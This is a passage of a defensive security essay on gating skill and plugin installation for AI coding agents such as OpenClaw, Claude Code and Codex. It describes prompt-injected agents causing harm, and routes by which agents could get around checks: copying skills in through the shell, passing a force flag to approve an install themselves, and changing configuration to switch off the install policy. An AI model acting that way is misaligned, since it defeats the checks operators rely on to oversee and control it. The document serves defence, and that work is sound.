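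The protection also varies greatly from one agent to another. Feng and colleagues counted a task as compromised if any of four runs caused verified harm, and they scored only tasks whose harmless version the agent could reliably complete. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caused harm on 20.9 percent of tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex on 63.6 percent. The researchers had turned off approval prompts and similar safeguards, so the rates might be lower under ordinary settings. GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4 percent of tasks in a minimal harness and 77.0 percent in Codex, although it was equally competent in both. Most models varied less between harnesses. Still, an operator who changes the model or the harness may greatly weaken a discretionary check without changing the check itself.

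An agent that resists injections is no less secure when a separate program always runs the scan. Its resistance then adds protection against malicious packages that the scanner misses.

### A second model as reviewer

Another proposal, already common practice, is to have a different model review the package. *SkillSecurer* (2026) names scanners from Cisco, NVIDIA and Tencent as representative of current tools that combine several methods or use a language model. Unlike a search for fixed patterns, a model can judge what an instruction is for.

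But a reviewing model has to read the package, so the attacker's text reaches it too. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) makes the general point that if one agent can fall for a trick, a second agent might fall for it too. The risk is probably greatest when both use the same model, since text that misleads one copy is likely to mislead another.

Anthropic designed auto mode with this danger in mind. The model that approves or blocks Claude's actions sees the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Hostile text in a file therefore does not reach this model directly, and Claude's explanations cannot sway its decision. The model can usually judge an action without this material. For example, sending passwords to an unknown address is suspicious whatever prompted it.

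A package reviewer cannot work this way, because it has to examine the hostile text. Limiting its powers still helps. A reviewer that has no tools and can only return a verdict may approve a malicious package, but it cannot run the package's commands. An attacker also has to mislead both the reviewer and the agent.

When Schmotz and colleagues tested models as reviewers, the models recommended between 88 and 99 percent of unaltered skills and usually identified the altered ones. Many also rejected altered skills when the operator's policy explicitly allowed the added action. The researchers concluded that such screening helps but is "not fully effective". Even without exposure to hostile text, Anthropic's reviewer missed 17 percent of 52 real overeager actions, mostly because it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

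A second model can be a useful scanner, though its accuracy compared with other scanners is a separate question. Using one does not determine who runs the review or who acts on the verdict. If the installing agent can choose not to request a review, the second model has the same weakness as any other optional check.

### A user who is watching

People approve most of what an agent puts in front of them, so a user who follows the session may still miss a skipped scan or accept a dangerous installation. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accept 97 percent of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode without such prompts.

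Anthropic tested whether users would refuse a dangerous command, since a high approval rate could simply reflect that most prompts are harmless. The 1,053 paid professional testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's reviewing model blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

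The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces manual approval. Users might also pay more attention to a question about installing a skill than to a routine prompt. They rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. They could treat a rare, clearly written installation warning more like a plan.

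Even an attentive user relies on the agent to ask them about a risk. If the agent skips the scan, there may be no warning to consider, and if it summarises the scan, the user sees the agent's account of the results.

### A fixed program decides and the model reports

Both arguments imply that a fixed program should run the check and decide what the result means, while the model explains the decision to the user. The check should run before installation. *SkillGate* (2026) calls this point the natural one for defence because an installed skill stays available to the agent.

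skills.sh's *Safe Skill Install*, a skill for Claude Code, goes part of the way. It contains a script, called the wrapper, that runs Cisco's scanner. The wrapper downloads the package into a temporary folder, removes the files' permission to run as programs, and scans them. It then sorts the result into one of four classes by fixed rules. No language model takes part in this classification, so text in the package cannot persuade the wrapper to change its verdict, although a malicious package may still escape the scanner.

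The wrapper reports its verdict as an exit code, a number a program returns when it finishes. What happens next depends on which of three modes the user chose.

| Exit code | Verdict | Manual mode (the default) | Auto-install mode | Secure mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | The agent asks the user | The agent installs the skill | The agent asks the user |
| 1 | Caution | The agent asks the user | The agent asks the user | The agent asks the user |
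| 2 | Unsafe | The agent warns the user and asks | The agent warns the user and asks | The agent refuses unless the user types a set phrase |
| 3 | Failed | The agent stops | The agent stops | The agent stops |

Code 3 means the scanner crashed, took longer than 120 seconds, returned unreadable output or examined no files. The wrapper treats a missing result as a failure, following the principle of fail-safe defaults.

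A fixed code also leaves the agent less to interpret, and scanner reports can be hard to interpret. *SkillSecurer* used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether scanners' findings referred to a malicious instruction that the researchers had inserted, and a manual review of 64 cases agreed with the model in 81.3 percent. The documentation for Safe Skill Install also tells the agent to read only the wrapper's short report, because the scanner's full output may contain hostile text from the package. Such text can still reach the agent through file names, which the short report includes.

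The weakness is in the second layer, where the agent both calls the wrapper and installs the package. If the agent never calls the wrapper, there is no verdict. skills.sh lists a hook that would intercept direct installation commands, but only as a possible future feature that would be off by default. The agent also chooses which source to submit, so the scan protects the user only if the agent then installs the same package.

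Exit codes 2 and 3 don't prevent anything by themselves either. The agent actions listed in the table are instructions in a SKILL.md file, and an agent that ignores them can still copy the folder into place. Secure mode's confirmation phrase has the same limitation, because it relies on the agent to wait until the user types it. In terms of the definition of a mandatory check, the wrapper stops the agent from deciding the verdict but still relies on the agent to enforce it.

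In Anthropic's auto mode, Claude Code itself requests a verdict from a model before carrying out any action that requires review, and it does not carry out actions the model blocks. If the model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and turns to the user. The equivalent for Safe Skill Install would be a wrapper that copies the approved files into place itself, on a machine where the agent has no other way to add a skill.

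## The routes by which a skill can reach an agent

An installer that copies only approved files controls one way of adding a skill, but most agents have several others. Anyone who can use another route can bypass the installer's check, so complete mediation requires checks on every route.

### Ten routes

OpenClaw's *Install plugins* lists the sources its installer accepts, and *Skills config* lists the sources its install policy covers. Plugins are relevant here because they can contain skills, which load when someone enables the plugin.

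| Route | How it works in OpenClaw | Does the install policy run? |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | The installer fetches a skill or plugin from ClawHub | Yes |
| Package registry | The installer fetches a plugin from npm | Yes |
| Git repository | The installer clones a repository | Yes |
| Local folder or archive | The installer copies a folder or unpacks a file | Yes |
| Linked folder | The installer records where a plugin's folder is and leaves the files there | Yes, when someone creates the link |
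| Project with its own skills | OpenClaw finds skill folders inside the workspace | No |
| Update | The installer replaces a package with a newer release | Yes |
| Dependency | The installer fetches other software that a package declares | Yes |
| Copy made with the shell | The agent writes a folder into a place from which it loads skills | No |
| Skill the agent writes | The agent saves a procedure it has worked out | No |

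A "yes" holds only if the operator has set up a policy, because the feature is off by default. For dependencies, the policy covers software that OpenClaw's installer fetches, but not an instruction in SKILL.md to install another program first, since the agent or the user does that by hand. Most of the malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected relied on such an instruction.

The routes by which skills reach one agent can also depend on another agent's settings. OpenClaw can install plugins from marketplaces that the user has registered in Claude Code, because it reads Claude's local list of them. An operator who reviews only OpenClaw's configuration could miss those sources.

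A check can run at four points: at the marketplace, in the installer, when the agent loads a skill, and in the operating system or the organisation's device management.

### At the marketplace

ClawHub began scanning skills systematically in February 2026, after the reports of malicious packages. The Hacker News covered the announcement, in which OpenClaw described a partnership with VirusTotal. The original pipeline had six steps:

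1. ClawHub packed a skill's files into an archive in a consistent way, so that the same release always produced the same archive.
2. It computed the archive's SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint that changes if any file changes.
3. It looked up the fingerprint in VirusTotal's database and used the existing verdict if there was one.
4. Otherwise it uploaded the archive for a new scan. This included Code Insight, a tool based on Google's Gemini model that summarises what the instructions and scripts do.
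5. It approved skills with a benign verdict, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones.
6. It scanned all active skills again every day, in case a clean skill had become malicious.

The fingerprint lookup saves time on files VirusTotal has already analysed, but it cannot help with a new skill. The model-based analysis was therefore more important, particularly because a harmful instruction in ordinary language does not match any virus signature, as OpenClaw acknowledged.

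In February, ClawHub ran the scan separately from publication. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub now keeps each release out of search, installation and download until automated checks pass. If the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out, ClawHub does not publish the release.

The scanners have changed too. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes the current audit, which combines NVIDIA's SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G and ClawHub's own ClawScan, and no longer includes VirusTotal. ClawScan considers the other scanners' findings, whether a skill's author has disclosed its powers, and whether those powers fit its stated purpose. Neither guide mentions the daily rescan of skills. The publishing guide mentions a nightly scan of plugins, but it uses a monitoring tool that never blocks publication.

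A published release can still have the status "Review", meaning users should read the findings before they install it. OpenClaw looks up a release's trust record before it downloads a community plugin, as it does for skills, but if the status is Review, it only prints the result with a link to the details and continues. If an agent ran the install command, the user may never see that message.

OpenClaw skips this lookup for official plugins that a user installs directly and for plugins that come with the program. The exemption is convenient and the risk is probably low, but by Anderson's rule about exempt programs, the accounts that publish official plugins become part of the security check. The exemption doesn't apply when the `claws add` command installs an official plugin as a dependency. In that case, OpenClaw looks up the plugin's record and requires someone to acknowledge a Review result.

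A marketplace can spend longer analyzing a release than a single user's computer can, because one scan serves everyone who installs it. It can also act on a publisher's whole record, which a single computer can't. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub can put a publisher under a hold, hide the affected content and make later releases start out hidden. But a marketplace can't check a skill that arrives from GitHub or a colleague's folder, and it has no information about what access a particular agent has. Its verdicts can also be wrong. Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026.

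### In the installer

An installer can check packages that never pass through a marketplace. It has the exact files, their source and their version, and it can apply rules specific to that machine. The sample policy in OpenClaw's manual, for instance, blocks plugins from local folders and allows everything else.

OpenClaw also prompts the user to confirm any plugin source other than ClawHub or its official catalogue. An agent with shell access can give this confirmation itself by passing `--force`, though the flag does not override the install policy. The `--dangerously-force-unsafe-install` flag, which the Privateclaw skill recommends, now does nothing.

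The installer acts only when someone uses it. OpenClaw does not run the install policy during a normal start of the Gateway, the long-running process that hosts its agents, so skills already in the folders load without a policy decision, however they got there. Turning the policy on therefore does not check the skills that users have already installed.

### When the agent loads a skill

Every skill has to load before the agent can use it as a skill, so a check at load time can cover all ten routes. OpenClaw already leaves out skills whose requirements are missing from the machine, but this check doesn't test whether they are safe. According to OpenClaw's guide to skills, a skill can also skip the check by declaring that it should always load. That is acceptable for a convenience feature, but a security check could not let a package exempt itself.

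A plugin can reach an agent without being installed or checked. GitLab's *GHSA-99qw-6mr3-36qr* (2026), a security advisory dated 13 March, reports that OpenClaw automatically loaded plugins from a particular folder inside the current project, without anyone having to install or trust them. If a user downloaded a malicious project and started OpenClaw in its folder, the project's plugin ran immediately. The advisory rates the flaw's severity 8.1 out of 10 and lists every version before 2026.3.12 as affected.

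Neither an install policy nor a marketplace scan would have helped those users, because the plugin came with the project and was never installed. OpenClaw fixed the flaw, and workspace plugins are now off by default. However, it still looks for skills in two folders inside the workspace. Skills are instruction files, not plugin code that runs on startup, so the danger is less immediate, but their descriptions enter the system prompt and the agent may follow the instructions later.

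A check at load must be fast, and it must finish before the skill's description reaches the model. OpenClaw builds its skill list at the start of each session and again when it detects a change to a SKILL.md file. Running several scanners and a model over every skill each time would be slow and expensive. A practical load check would look up an earlier verdict on the same files, so it depends on a slower check done elsewhere.

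### In the operating system and managed settings

The operating system controls which accounts can write to a folder. The same rule applies to every program an account runs, so it holds whether an installer, a shell command or a person tries to add a skill. The system can't judge whether the instructions in a file are harmful, but it can reserve the skills folders for an installer that checks them.

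Organisations can go further with device management software, which lets administrators configure employees' computers centrally. For example, they can allow plugins only from approved marketplaces, using Claude Code's `strictKnownMarketplaces` setting. According to PromptArmor, a security company that has compiled Claude Code's managed settings, leaving this setting undefined imposes no restriction, while an empty list blocks every marketplace.

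Claude Code applies the list when someone adds a marketplace, and again whenever it installs, updates or refreshes a plugin, even when it does so automatically. The later checks cover any marketplace that a user added before the company introduced the rule. A companion setting lists forbidden sources, and Claude Code checks it before downloading, so files from those sources never reach the disk.

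Employees cannot undo these settings with a command-line option or a project file, because Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* ranks an organisation's managed settings above both. Anthropic also supplies templates for common device-management systems, including Jamf, Intune and Group Policy. The list is mandatory for the employee and the agent but optional for the administrator.

A policy set on a device applies only to sessions that can read it. Anthropic's Cowork can run Claude Code directly on the user's computer, in a virtual machine on that computer, or in a remote virtual machine run by Anthropic. Anthropic says the device's policy is absent in both kinds of virtual machine. For those sessions, claude.ai applies the marketplace lists from the company's online admin console. A company that had set its list only through device management could believe it had blocked a route that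 was still open in remote sessions.

GitHub Copilot's managed settings include a key with the same name, `strictKnownMarketplaces`, which restricts plugin installation to listed marketplaces. An administrator identifies each marketplace by its GitHub repository or Git address. A company that uses both products can therefore apply much the same rule to each, but has to maintain it in two places.

OpenAI's Codex relies on a file of requirements that users cannot override. Administrators deliver it through a ChatGPT business account or device management. According to OpenAI, the file can include a list of approved MCP servers, and Codex disables any server whose name and identity do not both match an entry. The list limits what a plugin from an unapproved source can connect to, but it has no effect on a skill that consists only of instructions.

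The plugins that Codex offers depend on the user's subscription and workspace. OpenAI lists public and workspace directories, and a personal one for plugins that the user created or that others shared. PromptArmor notes that administrators can vary plugin access by role. It also warns that Codex has a second configuration file for managed defaults, which users can change during a session. A restriction placed in that file would therefore not be mandatory.

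Marketplace lists are effective against casual installation from unknown sources, but they approve whole marketplaces rather than individual packages. If a company allows a public marketplace, it accepts whatever that marketplace publishes later. The company has much more control if it lists only a private repository where staff review each package before adding it. Even then, the lists apply only to plugin marketplaces, so they don't cover a skill folder that somebody copies directly into place.

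### An agent that can write to its own skills folder

The hardest case is an agent with a shell and permission to write to the folders from which it loads skills. Suppose an operator's install policy blocks a skill from GitHub. To complete its task, the agent might still clone the repository with an ordinary Git command and copy the folder into its workspace. OpenClaw searches for SKILL.md files up to six levels deep. By default it also watches the skills folders for changes, so the new skill can be in the model's context on the agent's next turn.

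None of the checks that OpenClaw documents would stop this. The marketplace was not involved, the install policy never ran, and the filters that run when a skill loads check only compatibility. An operator can restrict an agent to a list of named skills, but OpenClaw doesn't restrict skills by default. The list matches the name in the skill's own file, so it can't distinguish an approved skill from a different one with the same name. OpenClaw's manual warns that the list does not limit what the agent can do through its shell.

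OpenClaw has an advisory check, `openclaw skills verify`, that retrieves ClawHub's verdict on an installed skill. Someone has to choose to run it, and a skill folder from outside ClawHub may have no record there.

### Skills the agent writes for itself

OpenClaw's agents also write skills as part of their normal work, through a feature called self-learning that is on by default. OpenClaw's *Self-learning* explains that the software starts a background review after ten model iterations in a conversation and a pause in activity. It sends the model a copy of the conversation with an instruction to look for a lesson worth keeping. During the review, the model can use only the tool that edits learned skills, and it can make at most one change. Most reviews change nothing. The agent may also save a skill during the conversation, after difficult work that the user is likely to request again.

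Skills that an OpenClaw agent writes for itself take effect without approval. OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* guide states that every change applies immediately and that learned skills bypass the operator's lists of permitted skills. If an operator gives an agent an empty list, intending it to have no skills, the agent will still have the ones it writes.

One mandatory check covers learned skills that the agent saves through the tool. A scanner examines the text, and the tool refuses to save the skill if the scanner reports a critical finding, such as a password in the file. Less serious findings do not block the save. The install policy does not list learned skills among the cases it covers, so an operator's own rules do not apply to them.

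Skills that an agent writes itself also need checking, because a user can ask the agent to learn from a web address, and a stranger's instructions may then end up in the skill. The Hacker News described a related case in which text on a web page led OpenClaw to add an attacker's instructions to a file in its own workspace. In later sessions, the agent would follow similar text in a learned skill as its own procedure, with nothing to show that it came from outside.

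OpenClaw used to save each new skill as an inactive proposal that the agent could not run until the user accepted it. However, GitLab's *GHSA-cqwv-9qjx-vxw2* (2026) reports that an agent's tool call could apply a skill even when the operator's setting required approval first. As with Safe Install's force flag, the agent could supply the approval itself. Version 2026.5.6 fixed this flaw.

OpenClaw has since replaced the proposals with saved versions and an undo button. Undo works well when an agent has learned a poor method, because the user can restore the earlier version after noticing the mistake. It is much weaker against malicious instructions, which may do their damage before anyone looks. OpenClaw's control panel shows notices of background changes, but chat channels don't by default, so someone who uses the agent only through a messaging app may not learn of a change.

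Operators can restore part of the old arrangement by switching background learning to "propose" mode, in which reviews save drafts that don't load until a person applies them. The agent can still create a skill directly when the user asks for one. Disabling the Skill Workshop plugin is stricter because it stops all learned skills from loading.

### Closing the gap

Restricting folder permissions is the simplest way to stop an agent from copying skills into its skills folders through the shell. The operator runs the agent's shell in a container, or under an account that can read those folders but not write to them, so that only the installer can write there. OpenClaw's manual recommends this kind of isolation for agents with a shell. Sandboxed sessions also lack the tool for saving learned skills, so sandboxing closes that route too.

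OpenClaw loads skills from personal and shared folders as well as from the workspace, so all of these locations need protection. The agent must not be able to edit the configuration file either, because that file can name additional folders to search. The workspace is harder to protect because the agent needs to write there to do its job. The operator has to make the skills folders inside it read-only while leaving the rest writable, and do the same for each new project.

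Checking skills as they load is more thorough because it does not depend on finding every folder. The operator would store the fingerprints of approved skills somewhere the agent cannot write. Before adding a skill's description to the prompt, OpenClaw would compute the fingerprint of the skill's whole folder and leave the skill out if it matched none of the stored ones. Unapproved skills copied through the shell or included in a project would then stay inactive. OpenClaw's documentation describes no such check, so its developers would have to add it.

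The check would mainly disrupt learned skills. Each time the agent corrected a step in one of its procedures, the skill's fingerprint would change and the skill would stop loading until someone approved the new version. That may be acceptable for an agent that handles company credentials, but someone whose personal assistant makes small corrections every week would probably switch the check off. A compromise would be to approve learned skills automatically in a sandbox without credentials and require a person's approval everywhere else.

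Neither remedy prevents the agent from opening a SKILL.md file in a downloaded repository and following it as it would any other document, which runs the skill without installing it. The effect is usually shorter-lived, because the skill's description does not enter the system prompt of later sessions, but a single session is enough to leak a password. To close this route, the operator has to restrict what the agent can download or what it can access while it works.

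## How an installer can enforce a check

An installer can enforce a check on the routes it controls by keeping a package out of the agent's folders until a separate program approves it. OpenClaw's install policy works this way, using an approval program supplied by the operator. The manual describes the exchange between OpenClaw and this program in enough detail to follow one installation from download to final copy.

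### From staging to commit

The installer first stages the package. For an npm plugin, OpenClaw prepares the files and their dependencies in a private directory. It completes its integrity checks and applies the install policy before the commit, when it replaces the installed directory. If the policy refuses a new version, the installed version stays unchanged.

Staging protects the machine only if nothing in the package runs before the decision. An npm package can contain scripts that npm normally runs during installation. OpenClaw therefore installs plugin dependencies with an npm option that disables these scripts, whatever the user's npm settings are.

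OpenClaw then runs the policy program directly, without a shell, using the full path in the operator's configuration. A shell treats some characters as commands, so an installer that pasted a package's name into a shell command would let the publisher influence what runs. OpenClaw avoids this by using only fixed arguments from the operator's configuration and sending the package's details separately, as data. Environment variables can contain secrets or change how a program behaves, so OpenClaw passes on only those the operator has named.

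The details arrive as a single object in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The manual's example is a request to install version 1.0.0 of a skill called "weather" from ClawHub.

| Part of the request | Value for the weather skill | What a rule could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A skill named "weather" | Treat skills and plugins differently |
| Staged path | A temporary folder that holds the files | Open the files and scan them |
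| Source | ClawHub, over the network, marked as not mutable | Accept packages only from certain sources |
| Origin | The registry's address and version 1.0.0 | Accept only a version that staff have reviewed |
| Request | A new skill installation | Apply stricter rules to new packages |
| OpenClaw version | 2026.6.1 | Refuse to install on an outdated version |

The staged path is the most important field because it gives the policy program access to the package's files, and only the files show what the package would do. The other fields describe where the package came from and what its publisher calls it. With the path, the policy program can run one or more scanners of the operator's choice.

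The program replies with another JSON object containing one of three decisions: allow, warn or block. A warning or a block must include a reason. Any reply may also list findings, each with a rule identifier, a message and a severity, so that the operator can see what led to the decision.

### Five outcomes for the weather skill

Suppose an operator writes a policy program that runs a scanner on the staged files and allows a ClawHub skill if the scanner finds nothing serious. The request to install the weather skill could then end in five ways.

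| What the program does | A possible cause | What OpenClaw does |
|---|---|---|
| Returns "allow" | The scanner found nothing | Installs the skill |
| Returns "block" and a reason | A script in the skill reads saved passwords | Refuses the skill |
| Returns "warn" and a reason | The skill contacts a server that the operator has not reviewed | Stops until someone acknowledges the warning |
| Returns a malformed answer | The scanner printed a progress message before the JSON | Refuses the skill |
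| Returns nothing within 10,000 milliseconds | The scanner was waiting for a slow language model | Refuses the skill |

OpenClaw installs a skill immediately only if the policy program returns "allow". After a warning, it continues only if someone types the skill's name or passes a dedicated flag, and it then runs the policy program again. An agent with shell access may be able to pass that flag, so an operator should have the program return "block" for anything the agent must never install.

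OpenClaw also refuses a package if the warning about it is too long to display. The limits are 100 findings and 4,000 characters for the whole notice. If OpenClaw shortened the notice instead, the user would be approving risks that the notice left out.

The fourth outcome covers many ordinary programming mistakes. The answer might lack a protocol version, use a word such as "approve" where OpenClaw expects "allow", or give a warning without a reason. OpenClaw also refuses the package if the program exits with an error code, even if it printed "allow" before crashing. If a finding is badly formed, however, OpenClaw ignores it and keeps the rest. This is reasonable because losing a detail from the explanation cannot turn a refusal into an approval.

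OpenClaw's default limit of ten seconds is enough for a search for fixed patterns but may be too short for a scanner that uses a language model. The wrapper in Safe Skill Install, for example, gives its scanner 120 seconds. Operators can raise OpenClaw's limit, but a second setting limits how long the program may run without printing anything. The manual's sample configuration sets both to ten seconds. If an operator copies the sample and raises only the first limit, OpenClaw will still refuse a package whenever the scanner prints nothing for ten seconds.

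### The same gate in pseudocode

Any installer could use a gate of this kind. A simplified version, which treats a warning as a refusal, needs only a few lines:

```text
install(package):
    staged = download package to a private folder
    approved = false

    try:
        answer = run policy program on staged, for at most 10 seconds
        if answer is valid and answer.decision is "allow":
            approved = true
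    if anything goes wrong:
        approved = false

    if approved:
        copy staged to the skills folder
    else:
        delete staged and report the refusal
```

The variable `approved` starts as false, and only one line can set it to true. The installer therefore needs no special rule to refuse a package when the program returns an unexpected answer.

A programmer could also write the gate the other way round, with `approved` starting as true and becoming false when the scanner reports a threat. As long as the scanner worked, both versions would install and refuse the same packages, and a test with one clean sample and one malicious sample would not distinguish them. They differ only when the scanner crashes, times out or returns nonsense, so a developer has to test those cases too.

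Reviewers could easily check code this short, which meets Anderson's third requirement. A real installer is much larger because it has to handle archives, Git repositories, npm packages and updates, and any of that code may fail to call the gate. OSV's *CVE-2026-62193* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, reports that some plugin installation code could skip the install policy in OpenClaw versions from 2026.6.5 until the fix in 2026.6.9.

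### When the check itself fails

Before version 2026.3.31, OpenClaw scanned plugins during installation, but the check failed open, meaning that installation could continue if the scan failed. OSV's *CVE-2026-41377* (2026) warns that attackers could exploit such failures to get untrusted plugins installed.

In an assessment reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-CWQ8-6F96-G3Q4* (2026), OpenClaw's maintainers considered the flaw real but of low severity because an operator still had to choose an untrusted package and the scan failure was visible. The OSV entry lists a slightly higher severity of medium, with a score of 5.1 out of 10.

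The maintainers' view is fair when a person types the commands, since someone who sees a failed scan can stop and investigate. It is less convincing when an agent installs the plugin to finish a task. The user may never read the failure message in the agent's command output, and the agent may treat it as a minor technical problem.

Scan failures are also unlikely to be random. If a scanner crashed at random on one package in a hundred, failing open would let about one malicious package in a hundred through unscanned. But if a publisher can build a package that crashes the scanner, failing open lets every copy of that package through. If the installer fails closed, the publisher gains nothing by crashing the scanner.

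The current install policy also fails closed when its configuration is incomplete or invalid. If an operator turns it on without naming a valid program, OpenClaw blocks all installations. If the operator doesn't specify whether the policy covers skills or plugins, it covers both.

Because OpenClaw fails closed, a broken policy program also blocks updates, including those that fix security flaws. OpenClaw limits the damage by applying the policy to each package separately in a bulk update, so refusing one does not hold up the others. Operators can also run `openclaw doctor --deep`, which sends the policy program a made-up installation request, to check that it works before they need it. Failing closed is probably still the better choice for most operators, because they can repair a broken program and retry the update, but they cannot undo the theft of a password by a malicious skill.

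### Protecting the policy program

An agent that could edit the policy program could make it approve everything. OpenClaw therefore examines the program file before running it, and it rejects the file unless it meets several conditions:

- A trusted account must own it. The owner of a file can usually change its contents or its permissions.
- Its permissions must be restricted, so that other accounts cannot write to it.
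- OpenClaw must be able to verify the folders above it. Someone who can write to a folder can often replace a file inside it without editing the file itself.
- It must be a regular file and not a symbolic link, which is a pointer to a file somewhere else. Anyone who could redirect the link could substitute a different program.

If the operator runs the policy as a script through an interpreter such as Node.js, the script file must meet these conditions too. Operators can also restrict OpenClaw to running policy programs from specific directories.

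These conditions cover the program but may not cover everything it uses. A policy program might read a list of approved publishers from a text file, load a code library or call a separate scanner. If the agent can write to any of these, it can change the decision without changing the program. The manual's sample program also finds Node.js by searching the folders in the `PATH` environment variable, so those folders need protection too. An operator can avoid most of these problems by keeping the program, its rules and its scanner in one place where the agent's account cannot write.

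### Settings that the agent could change

The configuration needs as much protection as the policy program. If an agent deletes the program, OpenClaw refuses to install anything, which is inconvenient but safe. But if the agent changes the policy's `enabled` setting from true to false, OpenClaw installs plugins and skills without this check.

OpenClaw has had security flaws of this kind. In sessions with the owner's authority, its agents used to have a tool called `gateway` that could change the configuration. A guard refused changes to any setting on a protected list. According to OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026), the list left out several settings that only the operator should control, including the sandbox policy, the switch that enables plugins and the configuration of MCP servers. A model under prompt injection could change these settings permanently. The developers fixed the flaw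 in version 2026.4.20 by protecting more settings.

The longer list was still incomplete. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) explains that the developers maintained the list by hand and that it had not kept up with the growing number of settings. A model under prompt injection could still change settings that affected command execution, credential forwarding and "operator policy controls", a category that would naturally include an install policy. The changes could survive a restart. OSV rates this flaw as high severity, although an attacker needed a session with access to the owner's tool.

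In version 2026.4.23, the developers replaced the list of forbidden settings with a list of permitted ones. The guard then let agents change only a few prompt and model settings and the rules for when the agent responds to mentions in a chat.

Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults also applies to these lists. A user will probably complain if the developers forget to permit a harmless setting, but a dangerous setting that they forget to forbid may go unnoticed.

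According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, the `gateway` tool can no longer write to the configuration at all. An agent has to request a change through a different tool, and OpenClaw handles the request according to the session's permissions. In a session with full access, it applies permitted changes without asking for approval.

Operators can require a person's approval for these requests, even in sessions with full access, by setting `tools.openclaw.autoApproveChanges` to false. The person must press a button or enter an approval command, and OpenClaw does not accept a plain "yes" in the chat. The request expires after ten minutes. The manual does not specify whether an agent with full access may change the install policy's settings, so an operator who relies on the policy should require approval.

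An agent with an unrestricted shell may not need to make a request, because the configuration is an ordinary file. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* advises treating anyone who can modify that file as a trusted operator. It also says that agents can, by default, run shell commands on the host machine without approval. But the advisory about the second flaw said that OpenClaw does not regard the model as trusted. These positions are compatible only if the operator prevents the agent's shell from writing to the configuration file.

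OpenClaw's *Policy as code* points out that denying an agent its file-writing tool does not make its shell commands read-only. The isolation that keeps the shell from writing to the skills folders therefore has to cover the configuration file as well.

An agent must have no way to change anything the gate depends on. That includes the switch that turns the gate on, the path to the policy program, the rules the program reads, and the sandbox settings that keep the shell away from all of these. Indirect ways of changing them must also be closed off, such as a request that the system approves automatically. If an agent needs to adjust some of its own settings, the developers should list the ones it may change and block changes to the rest.

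### What the operator has to supply

The install policy is off by default, so it restricts the agent only on machines where an operator has enabled it. On other machines, OpenClaw relies mainly on ClawHub's verdicts, because it no longer runs its own blocking scan for dangerous code during installation.

Once an operator enables the policy, how well it protects depends on the rules in the program. The manual's sample program is a useful demonstration of the format, but it blocks only plugins from local folders. It never opens the staged files, so it would approve the weather skill whatever the skill contained. If an operator installed the sample unchanged, the agent could not skip the check, but the check would block almost nothing.

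The sample also permits packages by default. It blocks a plugin only if the request describes the source as a local path, but that description is optional, so the sample would allow a plugin whose request omitted it. A safer program would list the conditions for approval and block everything else. For instance, it might allow a skill only if the source is ClawHub or the company's own repository and the scanner has finished and reported nothing above a chosen severity.

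A company with a security team can easily write such a program. Someone who runs OpenClaw as a personal assistant would have to choose a scanner, write the program, protect its files and restrict the agent's shell themselves. That work makes these users the least likely to use the feature, even though they have the least protection.

### Cisco's DefenseClaw

DefenseClaw, a security tool from Cisco, takes over more of this work by supplying the scanners and a set of default rules. It supports Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and OpenClaw, among other agents. It also checks packages at a different point. Cisco AI Defense's *Setup skill scanner* describes a watcher, a program that monitors the folders from which agents load skills. When a new skill appears there, the watcher quarantines and scans it, then returns it to its folder or keeps it in quarantine, depending on the result.

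The watcher responds to a new folder however it got there, so it can catch a skill that an agent copied into place with a shell command, which OpenClaw's install policy cannot do. However, the skill reaches the agent's folder before the check begins. Cisco states that a skill never executes until the scan is complete, but this depends on the watcher running and acting before the agent loads the skill. If the watcher has stopped, the skill stays in the folder unchecked, whereas OpenClaw's policy blocks the installation if its checking program has stopped working.

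According to Cisco AI Defense's *Admission gate*, DefenseClaw checks the package against lists of blocked and allowed items, runs the scanner, and then applies the operator's rules to the result. The rules assign an action to each severity level. In the default profile, DefenseClaw quarantines skills with high or critical findings but leaves skills with medium findings available to the agent.

Several options determine whether DefenseClaw actually blocks anything.

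| Option | Stricter choice | Looser choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | In action mode, high and critical findings can block a package | In observe mode, DefenseClaw only logs its findings |
| Policy profile | "Strict" also quarantines skills with medium findings | "Permissive" quarantines only skills with critical findings |
| Allow list | Packages that are not on the list face normal enforcement | Packages on the list skip automatic enforcement and sometimes the scan |
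| `--action` flag when installing a plugin | With the flag, the command applies the operator's rules | Without it, the command scans the plugin but does not apply the rules |

Cisco AI Defense presents these modes as a progression, in which an organisation starts safely and adds enforcement later. This is a sensible way to find false alarms before they interrupt anyone's work. But the check is only advisory in observe mode, so if a company never switches to action mode, DefenseClaw will record malicious packages without protecting the company from them.

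The `--action` flag is a more serious weakness for an agent that installs its own plugins, because whoever runs the command decides whether the rules apply. Cisco AI Defense's *defenseclaw plugin* describes the flag as something the user adds to the install command. The watcher also covers plugin folders and might catch the plugin afterwards, but the command alone is not a hard gate. An agent whose account can run the tool's commands for adding packages to the allow list could also exempt a package from enforcement, so the rule about the gate's own settings applies here too.

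It is also unclear whether DefenseClaw fails closed. Its "scan-error" verdict means that no scanner was available or that the scanner failed, but the documentation does not explain what happens to the package in that case. An operator should test this before relying on the tool, for example by disabling the scanner and adding a harmless skill.

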